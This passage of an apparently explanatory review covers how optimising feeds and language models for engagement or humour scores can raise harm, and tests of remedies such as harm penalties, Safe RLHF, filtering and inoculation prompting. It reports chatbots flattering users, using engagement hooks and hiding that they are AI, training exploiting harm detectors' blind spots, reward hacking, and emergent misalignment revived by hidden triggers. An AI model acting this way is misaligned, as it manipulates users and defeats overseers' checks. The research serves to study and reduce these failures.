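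A modified ranking avoided much of this problem by placing the less hostile tweet first when scores were tied, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. Both rankings were simulated using a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had already chosen, so they do not show how people would react to such a feed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

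### Replies as a possible cause

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that engagement ranking promotes content that conflicts with users' values partly because disagreement often prompts people to reply. They studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and the researchers compared these labels with the values users said they held.

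The researchers measured agreement with a correlation that runs from −1, for opposite orderings of the values, to +1, for identical ones. On average, users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

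Users mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. The content they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats its values correlated slightly negatively with their own. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, if every other action counted as much as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the weighted total.

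Arguing with a post could therefore cause the feed to show more like it, which would provoke more arguments. This explanation is plausible but untested. The study was observational, and its labelled engagement data came from only 149 participants. Promoting values that a user does not share is not necessarily harmful, since it could expose them to other points of view.

### Whether feeds change people's attitudes

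Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading individual tweets, and such feelings may not last. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a field experiment with 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers cut the content that participants saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Participants then saw less uncivil language, but the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards political opponents and belief in false claims.

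That experiment changed which sources people saw, not whether the feed ranked posts by engagement. A 2023 study by Guess and colleagues is a closer comparison because it tested the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms. Milli and colleagues report that the study found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

These results make it less likely that a feed quickly changes its readers' general attitudes. They do not show that the ranking is harmless, because people targeted by hostile posts can suffer even if other readers' attitudes stay the same. Experiments on individual users also miss any effect of ranking on what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, authors may learn to write more of them, which would then appear in chronological feeds too.

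In a more recent experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with high hostility towards political opponents lower in people's Twitter feeds, and users did not like or share posts any less. This suggests that hostile content may not be essential to engagement, though Milli and colleagues, who describe the result, consider the evidence far from conclusive. If the result holds up, a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

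### Engagement-seeking behaviour in current chatbots

Chatbots can encourage engagement more directly than feeds, for example by flattering users or giving them reasons to keep talking. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for such behaviour. They used 969 opening messages drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, about two thirds of them rewritten to make bad responses more likely. A language model then checked the replies for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour.

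One of these was the "engagement hook", meaning any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. Others included unrequested flattery, deferring to a user who is wrong, claiming to have emotions and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships.

| Model | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
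| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Grok went from the highest failure rate to the lowest in 19 months, while open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60 per cent. Across all 26 models, replies failed 54 per cent of the checks for flattery and 63 per cent of those for replacing human relationships. Another of the most common failures was not disclosing that the chatbot was an AI when a user seemed to treat it as a person, and even Grok-4.7 failed 53 per cent of the checks for this. The overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide to any one behaviour, and a chatbot with a low rate may still use engagement hooks.

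The percentages do not estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues included a check only if at least one of three older models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had failed it. This could favour models from other companies, since the test concentrates on the weaknesses of those three. But it probably does not explain all of Grok-4.7's advantage, because models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were not used in the selection either, and they did badly.

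Huang and colleagues had published the opening messages in May 2026, before the release of Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, so developers could have trained their models to pass. To check for this, the researchers also used 229 longer conversations they had kept private. The same two models had the lowest failure rates. Grok-4.7 failed at least one check in 39 per cent of these conversations, compared with 32 per cent of the opening messages. Part of this increase is expected, because a longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to fail.

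A failed check identifies behaviour that earlier research has linked to risk, but it does not show that a user was harmed. Some lawsuits do allege harm. Huang and colleagues cite *Raine v. OpenAI*, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a teenager who first used it for homework and later began to confide in it. They note that the claims in such lawsuits are allegations, not court findings.

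The audit also measured only the models' replies and did not compare versions trained with and without a reward for engagement, so it cannot show how much of the flattery came from such a reward and how much from imitating human conversation or from instructions to be friendly. The improvement in Grok does show that capable chatbots need not have a high failure rate. Changing the limit on Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning made almost no difference to its failure rate, which stayed between 30.8 and 31.6 per cent across four versions.

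## Tests of remedies that change the score or filter the output

If tuning a model for a score makes its output more harmful, the developer can change the score or check each output before releasing it. The right choice depends on why harmful outputs score well. A more accurate scorer helps only if they score well because of the scorer's mistakes. Penalties, limits and filters can work whatever the cause, but they all rely on a harm detector, and optimisation can still favour harmful outputs that the detector misses.

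### Correcting the scorer

Suppose a humour scorer adds half a point for swearing, although swearing makes the jokes no funnier. If 60 per cent of a model's harmful jokes contain swearing and 10 per cent of its harmless ones do, this mistake adds 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25 to the reward gap.

A developer can correct the mistake by training the scorer to give the same score to jokes that differ only in their swearing. Another method trains the scorer to produce two numbers, one that varies with the amount of swearing and one that does not, and then discards the first. Like Larson's laughter filter, both methods work only if someone has noticed the problem.

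Suppose the total reward gap is 0.5, swearing accounts for half of it, and the base model's harm rate is 10 per cent. Tuning at β = 2 would raise the harm rate to 23.2 per cent with the original scorer and to 15.5 per cent with a corrected one. The rise from 10 to 15.5 per cent would come from the audience's real preference for harmful jokes, which an accurate scorer would reproduce.

A more accurate scorer could increase harm. If the audience's preference were worth 0.5 and a crude scorer picked up only half of it, replacing the crude scorer with an accurate one would raise the harm rate from 15.5 to 23.2 per cent.

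A developer could train a scorer to give no points for stereotypes that the audience enjoys. This would in effect be a harm penalty, and it would make the scorer less accurate about what people find funny.

Developers can also train an ensemble of scorers separately, for example on different samples of the same votes, and use their average or lowest score. Suppose one scorer in three gives an emoticon 3 extra points and the other two give it none. Averaging cuts the bonus to 1 point, and taking the lowest score removes it. But if all three scorers give a stereotype an extra half point, that bonus remains under both rules.

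Ensembles therefore help with mistakes that differ between scorers, but not with mistakes the scorers share or with harmful output that the audience really does prefer. The three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement with false beliefs on a similar share of prompts. If these were mostly the same prompts, averaging the three scores would have changed little. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and taking the lowest score may penalise original jokes if scorers disagree most about unusual text.

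An ensemble can do more if each scorer learns from a different audience. If each of the two groups of raters in the earlier example has its own scorer, the lowest score is 1.5 for the harmful punchline and 3 for the harmless one. Ranking the punchlines by their lowest score therefore puts the harmless one first, however large group A is. But group A misses the joke it likes best, and the scores still don't reflect the views of people in neither group.

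These examples are calculations, not test results, so they show only what the methods could do.

### The smallest penalty that stops harm rising

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest harm penalty, λ, that keeps harm from rising, on the assumption that the harm detector makes no mistakes.

Ideal training reweights each output by e^(β × score). Let m₁ be the average of this factor over the base model's harmful outputs, and m₀ the average over its harmless ones. Then

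odds of harm after tuning = odds of harm in the base model × m₁ / m₀

Subtracting λ from the score of every harmful output multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). The harm rate stays where it was if the two averages are then equal:

e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, tuning already reduces harm and the penalty is zero.

When both sets of scores follow bell curves, the formula becomes

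λ = difference in means + (β/2) × difference in variances

where each difference is the harmful value minus the harmless one. In the worked example where harmful jokes scored 0.5 higher with the same spread, the penalty is 0.5 at any optimisation pressure. In the other example, harmful jokes scored 0.2 lower on average but had a variance of 1.44 instead of 1. The penalty there is 0.22β − 0.2, which comes to 0.24 at β = 2 and 0.46 at β = 3. A developer who set it at 0.24 and then trained at β = 3 would see harm rise from 10 to about 18 per cent.

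Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more harmful than the base model, this correction produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to what training without a penalty would have produced. The relative frequencies of any two harmless jokes stay the same. The loss of score can be small. In the example with equal spreads, training at β = 2 raises the average score by 2.07 without the penalty and by 2.00 with it, because many harmless jokes also score well. The loss would be larger if nearly all the best-scoring jokes were harmful.

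The penalty only keeps the harm rate at the base model's level, so a developer who wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty. In the equal-spread example, reducing the rate from 10 to 1 per cent takes a penalty of 1.7 at β = 2.

Measuring m₁ is also hard when the pressure is high, because a few very high scores dominate the average. In the example with the wider spread, the jokes that contribute most to the average at β = 3 score around 4.1, and only about one harmful joke in 6,300 scores that high. Since one joke in ten is harmful, a developer would have to generate about 63,000 jokes to expect one harmful joke that scores that high.

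Strictly, every prompt needs its own penalty. Shapira and colleagues consider this too demanding at scale and doubt that the penalties would carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps average harm from rising, though harm can still rise on some prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have a reward gap of 1 and the rest have no gap, and all prompts start with a harm rate of 10 per cent and have equal spreads. At β = 1, a single penalty of about 0.6 holds the average at 10 per cent, but harm rises to 14 per cent where there is a gap and falls to 6 per cent where there is none.

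Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with either version of the penalty, so its practical cost is unknown.

### A penalty tested on sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty, though they did not use this formula to set its size. They built their detector from the reward model's own activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up. Papadatos and Freedman fitted one using about 400 labelled answers, then replaced the reward with

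reward − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ so that, among answers to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

The probe's training data included some examples in which agreeing with a user who is right did not count as sycophancy. A detector for stereotypes would need similar examples, such as jokes that mention an ethnic group without stereotyping it. Otherwise the penalty would discourage any mention of the group.

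The test used requests for comments on 300 poems, each stating whether the user liked the poem. An open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments per request, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 then judged how far the tone followed the user's opinion. When they selected with UltraRM, a public reward model, the comments became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, they became less sycophantic.

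GPT-4 made these judgements independently of the probe, so the improvement was more than a better score from the probe used in the reward. But the probe's training examples included comments on other poems, so the test was easier than one on a new kind of task would have been. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't measure whether the selected comments were less useful in other ways.

Selection with another public reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that this model may have avoided a human bias because it learned only from machine-generated preferences, or because it was too small to learn the bias. A score that already reduces sycophancy needs no penalty under Shapira and colleagues' formula. A developer should therefore measure how the score in use relates to sycophancy before adding a penalty.

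### Holding measured harm under a limit

Developers can adjust the penalty during training instead of calculating it in advance. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model. They used the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels to train a cost model, which gives a response a score above zero when it predicts that the response is unsafe.

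Training then looks for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost under a limit. At each step it favours responses with a high value of

reward − λ × cost

and then updates λ. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Applied to the example with the wider spread, this procedure could find the growing penalty without anyone having to estimate m₁.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On test prompts that included many designed to provoke harm, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human raters' helpfulness rating of the final model was also 364 Elo points higher, which implies that they would prefer it to the original for helpfulness in about 89 per cent of comparisons.

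The improvement cannot be attributed to the adaptive penalty alone, because every round also used newly labelled responses. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the training set. A more direct test compared the adaptive penalty with seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive penalty.

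Asking crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately also made their labels more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 per cent about safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. A humour project could likewise ask raters separately how funny and how harmful a joke is, instead of which joke they prefer, but it would have to pay for both sets of ratings.

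*Safe RLHF* limits only average harm. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero despite one very harmful response.

The method may also have been tested on an easier problem than humour. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset labelled in the same way, reports no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and safety labels. If that was also true in Dai and colleagues' experiments, raising helpfulness would not by itself have pushed the model strongly towards harm, whereas optimising for a humour scorer that favours toxic jokes would.

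Later methods enforce the limit differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. The newer method aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the adaptive penalty to models that handle images as well as text.

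*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs and so could address cases where a good average hides a few very harmful responses. But any guarantee of this kind covers only harm as the cost model measures it.

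### Tweets rewritten for engagement

Optimisation can increase harm even when nobody trains the model. In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4's tweets became more toxic when it repeatedly revised them to attract more engagement. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested a remedy.

In each run, a model writes a tweet on a given topic, then repeatedly receives its latest version with a request to make it more engaging. Small changes in tone can accumulate across revisions, so more rounds act like greater optimisation pressure.

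Wan and colleagues scored every version with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, and checked whether toxicity tended to rise during a run. If revision had no effect, toxicity would rise in about half of the runs by chance.

Wan and colleagues' remedy, LCO, first has the model list a few specific rules for avoiding harm in the task and adds them to its instructions. The model then writes five candidate tweets. After Perspective scores them, the model combines the less toxic ones into two new tweets and rewrites more toxic ones into another two. GPT-4o chooses from all nine, and the system stops if every candidate breaks the rules. They describe this choice as a balance between safety and effectiveness, but safety is the only criterion in the selection prompt they print for tweets.

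The tests compared LCO with two simpler safeguards. One asks the model whether its tweet is harmful and makes it try again if the answer is yes. The other tells the model to put safety before engagement. The table shows the share of runs in which toxicity rose.

| Model | No safeguard | Model checks its own tweets | Safety-first instruction | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.54% | 58.76% | 42.10% | 46.15% |
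| GPT-4 | 76.00% | 74.46% | 70.00% | 36.73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.75% | 60.00% | 35.00% | 42.85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.00% | 57.89% | 70.00% | 52.63% |

LCO made the largest difference with GPT-4. The safety-first instruction did better than LCO on two of the four models and needs much less computation. Much of LCO's benefit seems to come from its rules. With GPT-4, the rules alone reduced the share to 41.66 per cent, while generating and recombining candidates without the rules reduced it only to 60.52 per cent.

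The researchers also had four copies of a model compete for ten rounds. After each round, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging tweet, and all four copies started the next round from it. When the model was GPT-4, toxicity rose in 68.88 per cent of runs without a safeguard and in 26.08 per cent of runs with LCO.

These figures measure how often toxicity rose but not by how much, so a tweet that became slightly ruder counts the same as one that became abusive. Perspective both helped steer the candidates and measured the result, so toxic tweets it missed would have counted as successes. GPT-4o's final choice makes the result less dependent on Perspective, but human ratings would have been a better check.

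Engagement, as judged by GPT-3.5 rather than a real audience, continued to rise with LCO. Wan and colleagues report time and text processing for a different set of tasks, in which the model used software tools. There, LCO with five candidates processed nearly seven times as much text as the unprotected model and took 12.5 seconds on average instead of 2.6.

### Filtering before choosing the funniest

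A simpler safeguard discards every joke that a harm detector flags and then picks the funniest of the rest. This is the same as a penalty so large that no flagged joke can be picked. It works regardless of why harmful jokes score well, and a developer can use it without retraining the model.

The number of candidate jokes a filter discards depends heavily on the detector. To keep an average of five jokes per set-up in Dogra and colleagues' audit, a developer would need to generate about eight if filtering with the prompted toxicity detector and about 17 if filtering with the toxicity classifier. If the classifier's labels were independent across jokes for the same set-up, it would reject all of an initial five jokes about 18 per cent of the time.

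A filter would also discard some harmless jokes. The prompted detector mistook most serious headlines for toxic text, so a filter based on it would remove most news satire.

Selecting the funniest jokes after filtering can partly reverse the filter's reduction in the harm rate. In the equal-spread example, suppose that a detector catches 80 per cent of the harmful jokes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Among the jokes that pass, 2.3 per cent are harmful. If the harmful jokes it misses score as well as the ones it catches, choosing the funniest of 50 that pass raises the harm rate to about 6 per cent, still far below the 24 per cent that best-of-50 selection produces without a filter.

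The self-checking model in the tweet experiment is the closest of these tests to a filter, and its results were poor for two of the four models. With GPT-4, the share of runs with rising toxicity barely changed, and with GPT-3.5 it was slightly higher than without the check. This may be because a yes-or-no check allows toxicity to rise as long as every tweet stays below the threshold. The model may also fail to recognise harm in the kind of text it tends to write. Wan and colleagues did not test a filter with a separate detector.

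### How optimisation gets past the detector

A harm detector added to the reward is a second proxy score, standing in for harm as the humour score stands in for funniness. The model can score well on it by producing fewer harmful jokes or by producing harmful jokes that the detector misses.

This version of the equal-spread example uses a detector that catches 80 per cent of the harmful jokes without false alarms, and a penalty large enough to eliminate every joke it flags. The harmful jokes it misses carry no penalty, so they keep their 0.5-point advantage and become more common as the pressure rises.

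| Optimisation pressure (β) | Harm rate without a penalty | Harm rate with the penalty | Harm rate according to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 14.1% | 0% |

The penalty reduces harm considerably at every level of pressure. But at β = 4 the tuned model is more harmful than the original model was without a penalty, and the detector flags none of its jokes. A larger penalty would not help, because it would still apply only to flagged jokes.

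Results in practice could be worse if the jokes the detector misses score higher than the ones it catches, or if training leads the model to new wording that the detector doesn't recognise. The punchline "It used to stop serving at five" contains no insult, and its stereotype is clear only to a reader who connects it with the Irish colleague in the set-up. A detector that relies on abusive words would probably miss it. A toxicity penalty also doesn't discourage invented facts in a sales pitch.

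Shapira and colleagues warn of the same problem with sycophancy. An answer can support a false belief through the points it includes, without stating agreement. Optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting the detector's systematic errors. Papadatos and Freedman also caution that probes can be brittle.

*Safe RLHF* contains a possible sign of this difficulty. Its cost model correctly classified 95.62 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.54 per cent in the second and 85.88 per cent in the third. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model each round, so even a detector trained on recent responses made more mistakes. The chatbot may not have learned to evade detection, however, since the prompts designed to provoke harm also made the later rounds harder.

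The best protection is to measure harm with something that played no part in the reward. Dai and colleagues had people label the final model's responses, so the 2.45 per cent rate includes harmful responses that the cost model would have missed. It is therefore stronger evidence than the toxicity results for LCO, which came from a scorer that had helped steer the tweets.

A developer can also check the harm detector used in the reward against human ratings or a separate detector during training. If the reward's detector finds less and less harm but the other measure shows no improvement, the model is probably exploiting the first detector's blind spots. The developer can then label some of the missed outputs and retrain that detector on them. More tuning may expose new blind spots, so the labelling has to continue as long as the training does.

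## Tests of remedies that change the data, the instructions or the training

A developer can keep the same humour score and change the model's instructions, the jokes it learns from or the way training adjusts it. The developer can also optimise less hard. Several of these methods don't need a harm detector, so the model has no detector to exploit.

### Asking for inoffensive jokes

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to avoid harmful output. Dogra and colleagues reused the set-ups from their audit but told the models to complete each joke "without being offensive". They published results for two models.

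| Model | Instruction | Stereotypical jokes | Toxic jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | Ordinary | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| | Inoffensive | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Ordinary | 60.9% | 27.1% |
| | Inoffensive | 43.9% | 26.1% |

Stereotyping fell by 9 and 17 percentage points, but toxicity barely changed. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned. They suggest that for many joke set-ups, a model has no likely punchline that is both funny and non-toxic.

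The test can't establish that, because humour scores for the new jokes were not reported. The detector may also have kept flagging grim subjects, which a model can joke about without offending anyone. The small fall in toxicity is also unreliable. With ordinary instructions, Ministral 8B's toxic share was 27.1 per cent in this test and 33.3 per cent in the main audit, a difference about six times as large as the effect of the new instruction.

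An instruction lowers the harm rate at the start of tuning, but tuning can raise it again. If stereotypical jokes scored half a point higher than other jokes, and the scores of both groups had the same spread, training at β ≈ 1.4 would bring Ministral 8B's stereotyping rate from 43.9 per cent back up to 60.9 per cent. El and Zou instructed their models to stay faithful to their sources, but harm still rose in most comparisons.

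### Removing harmful jokes from the training data

*CleanComedy* filtered harmful jokes out of the data before training. The researchers merged public collections of English and Russian jokes, removed duplicates and used toxicity classifiers to discard threats, obscenity, insults and identity-based hate. This missed many metaphorical insults, so they used another classifier to label the remaining jokes by theme and dropped those labelled political, racist or offending. They then grouped the rest by topic and deleted whole groups, including jokes about religion, nations, disabilities, pregnancy and divorce. About 44,000 English and 41,000 Russian jokes remained.

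People then rated 100 jokes from each source below, with at least three raters per joke. They scored each joke from 1 to 5 for funniness and said whether they found it inappropriate.

| Source of the jokes | English: funniness | English: inappropriate | Russian: funniness | Russian: inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection before toxicity filtering | 2.72 | 26.1% | 2.77 | 20.9% |
| Filtered collection | 2.96 | 11.4% | 2.84 | 11.4% |
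| Llama 3.1 8B trained on filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13.4% | 1.68 | 4.0% |
| The same model after training on funniness ratings | 2.02 | 15.4% | 1.74 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.65 | 4.0% | 2.07 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9.3% | 2.38 | 4.7% |

Filtering roughly halved the share of inappropriate jokes without making the collection less funny. Funniness rose slightly, but the rises could be due to chance. Most of the raters were in their twenties and almost none were native English speakers, so the English ratings are weak evidence of what an English-speaking audience would enjoy.

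The models trained on the filtered jokes wrote jokes that were much less funny than the filtered jokes themselves. *CleanComedy* suggests that raters may have found the Russian models' clean jokes boring. But the filtered Russian jokes written by people scored slightly higher than the unfiltered ones, so cleanness alone is a poor explanation for the models' low scores.

Filtering also did not guarantee clean output. In English, the model trained on filtered jokes produced more inappropriate jokes than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The *CleanComedy* researchers started from the version without that training, and filtering the new data could not remove what the model had already learned. They did not train a model on the unfiltered collection for comparison, so the filter's effect on a model's output is unknown.

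In the second stage of training, researchers tuned the model on people's humour ratings and measured harm before and after, which is rarely done. The tuning used 1,000 rated jokes and made the model more likely to produce the funnier ones. The share of inappropriate output rose by 2 percentage points in English and fell by 0.7 points in Russian, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Funniness hardly changed either, so the result is little evidence of what successful tuning would do. The training jokes had also been through the filters, which left little harmful content to reward.

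### How a narrow habit can spread

A few harmful training examples can have a disproportionate effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original case, as described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a model that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

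A model trained on cruel jokes might likewise become crueller in conversations unrelated to humour, though nobody appears to have tested this. Training on a reward can cause bad behaviour to spread in this way. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it did so in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, after a model learned to earn rewards by gaming the checks on its work.

Mixing harmless examples with bad ones can hide the spread of misalignment without preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation, then asked it open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0 per cent when they asked for answers formatted as Python code. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the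 rate in that format was still 22.3 per cent.

The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on harmless examples reduced the problem more. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless examples, gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding format, about ten times its rate without that format.

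If the same is true of jokes, a model trained on a mixture of harmless and cruel ones could pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when a conversation turns playful. To detect this, a developer would need to ask the same safety questions in a joking context.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

Inoculation prompting tries to stop a model from learning a bad trait by asking for that trait during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced it in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. For humour, it could work as follows:

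1. The developer collects jokes that score well but are often cruel, such as the highest-scoring of five punchlines for each set-up.
2. The developer adds an instruction such as "Write a cruel joke" to every training prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these prompts and jokes as usual.
4. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out.

The instruction already makes the model likely to write something cruel, so the model learns less cruelty from the examples. It still has to learn whatever else makes the jokes funny. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model almost always replied in English, and often in capitals.

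Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for how much of a trait the model learns:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training examples − level the instruction already produces)

The left side is the change when the instruction is absent. k measures how well training with the instruction carries over when the model is used without it. In a small test covering 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

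Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's jokes are cruel, compared with 60 per cent of the training jokes. Ordinary fine-tuning would eventually raise the model's rate to 60 per cent. If an instruction to be cruel already produces cruel jokes half the time, the formula with k = 1 predicts a rise of only 10 points, to 20 per cent.

The same formula predicts when inoculation will reduce how much humour the model learns. Suppose the model's jokes average 2 out of 5 for funniness and the training jokes average 4. If asking for cruelty leaves the model's average at 2, the model can still learn the full 2 points. If asking for cruelty raises its average to 3.5, only half a point is left to learn. Inoculation would therefore work best when cruelty merely accompanies the humour, and would lose most of the improvement when cruelty is what makes the jokes funny.

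Wichers and colleagues saw both outcomes with other traits. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training led the model to learn to be playful but almost not at all to be brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

### How well inoculation worked

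The test closest to humour used replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Wichers and colleagues selected 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic, then trained a small model on them. Four of the five inoculation instructions reduced harassment more than asking for respectful replies only after training. They also made the model's replies slightly more persuasive, although this may only be because the language model that scored persuasiveness gave politer replies higher scores.

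Instructions that made the model produce more harassment before training tended to prevent more of it after training, with a correlation of 0.69. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without training a model for each. But small differences in wording can matter. In a test on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Asking the model to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers.

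Tan and colleagues used inoculation to stop narrow habits from spreading. They trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three, even the harmless tastes, made the model misbehave more widely. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in every case.

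The inoculated models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code. A training instruction that asks for malice in general could therefore keep malice out of a joke-writing model's other conversations without making its jokes any kinder. To change the jokes, a developer would probably have to ask for their specific kind of cruelty during training.

Both papers tested fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to be cruel would make the model try cruel jokes more often, and a humour scorer might reward them. Wichers and colleagues propose generating outputs with ordinary instructions and adding the inoculation instruction only when updating the model. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues used this kind of approach in 2025 and found that it could reduce exploitation of a faulty reward.

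The largest reported success comes from production training at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent (cited in Riché, Tan and colleagues, *Inoculation Adapters*, 2026).

### Instructions that bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models can still behave badly on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Some harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, brought misaligned answers back.

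One of the strongest triggers closely resembled the outdated instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. It had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. The experiment shows that the same instruction can be harmless for one model and dangerous for another, but it is not evidence about how xAI trained Grok.

A request to be funny can bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all written in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up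 to 90 per cent of replies from some of those nine models, while others never called themselves Hitler.

Shared wording seems to explain this better than humour does, because telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only instructions very close to the original brought it back. Humour products often include instructions about comic roles, so developers who use inoculation should test it with the wording their product will use.

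Training on a model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation instruction afterwards, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

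### Changing activations during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's activations instead of its instructions. Researchers first have the model answer a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to show a trait and once with an instruction to avoid it. They then calculate

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

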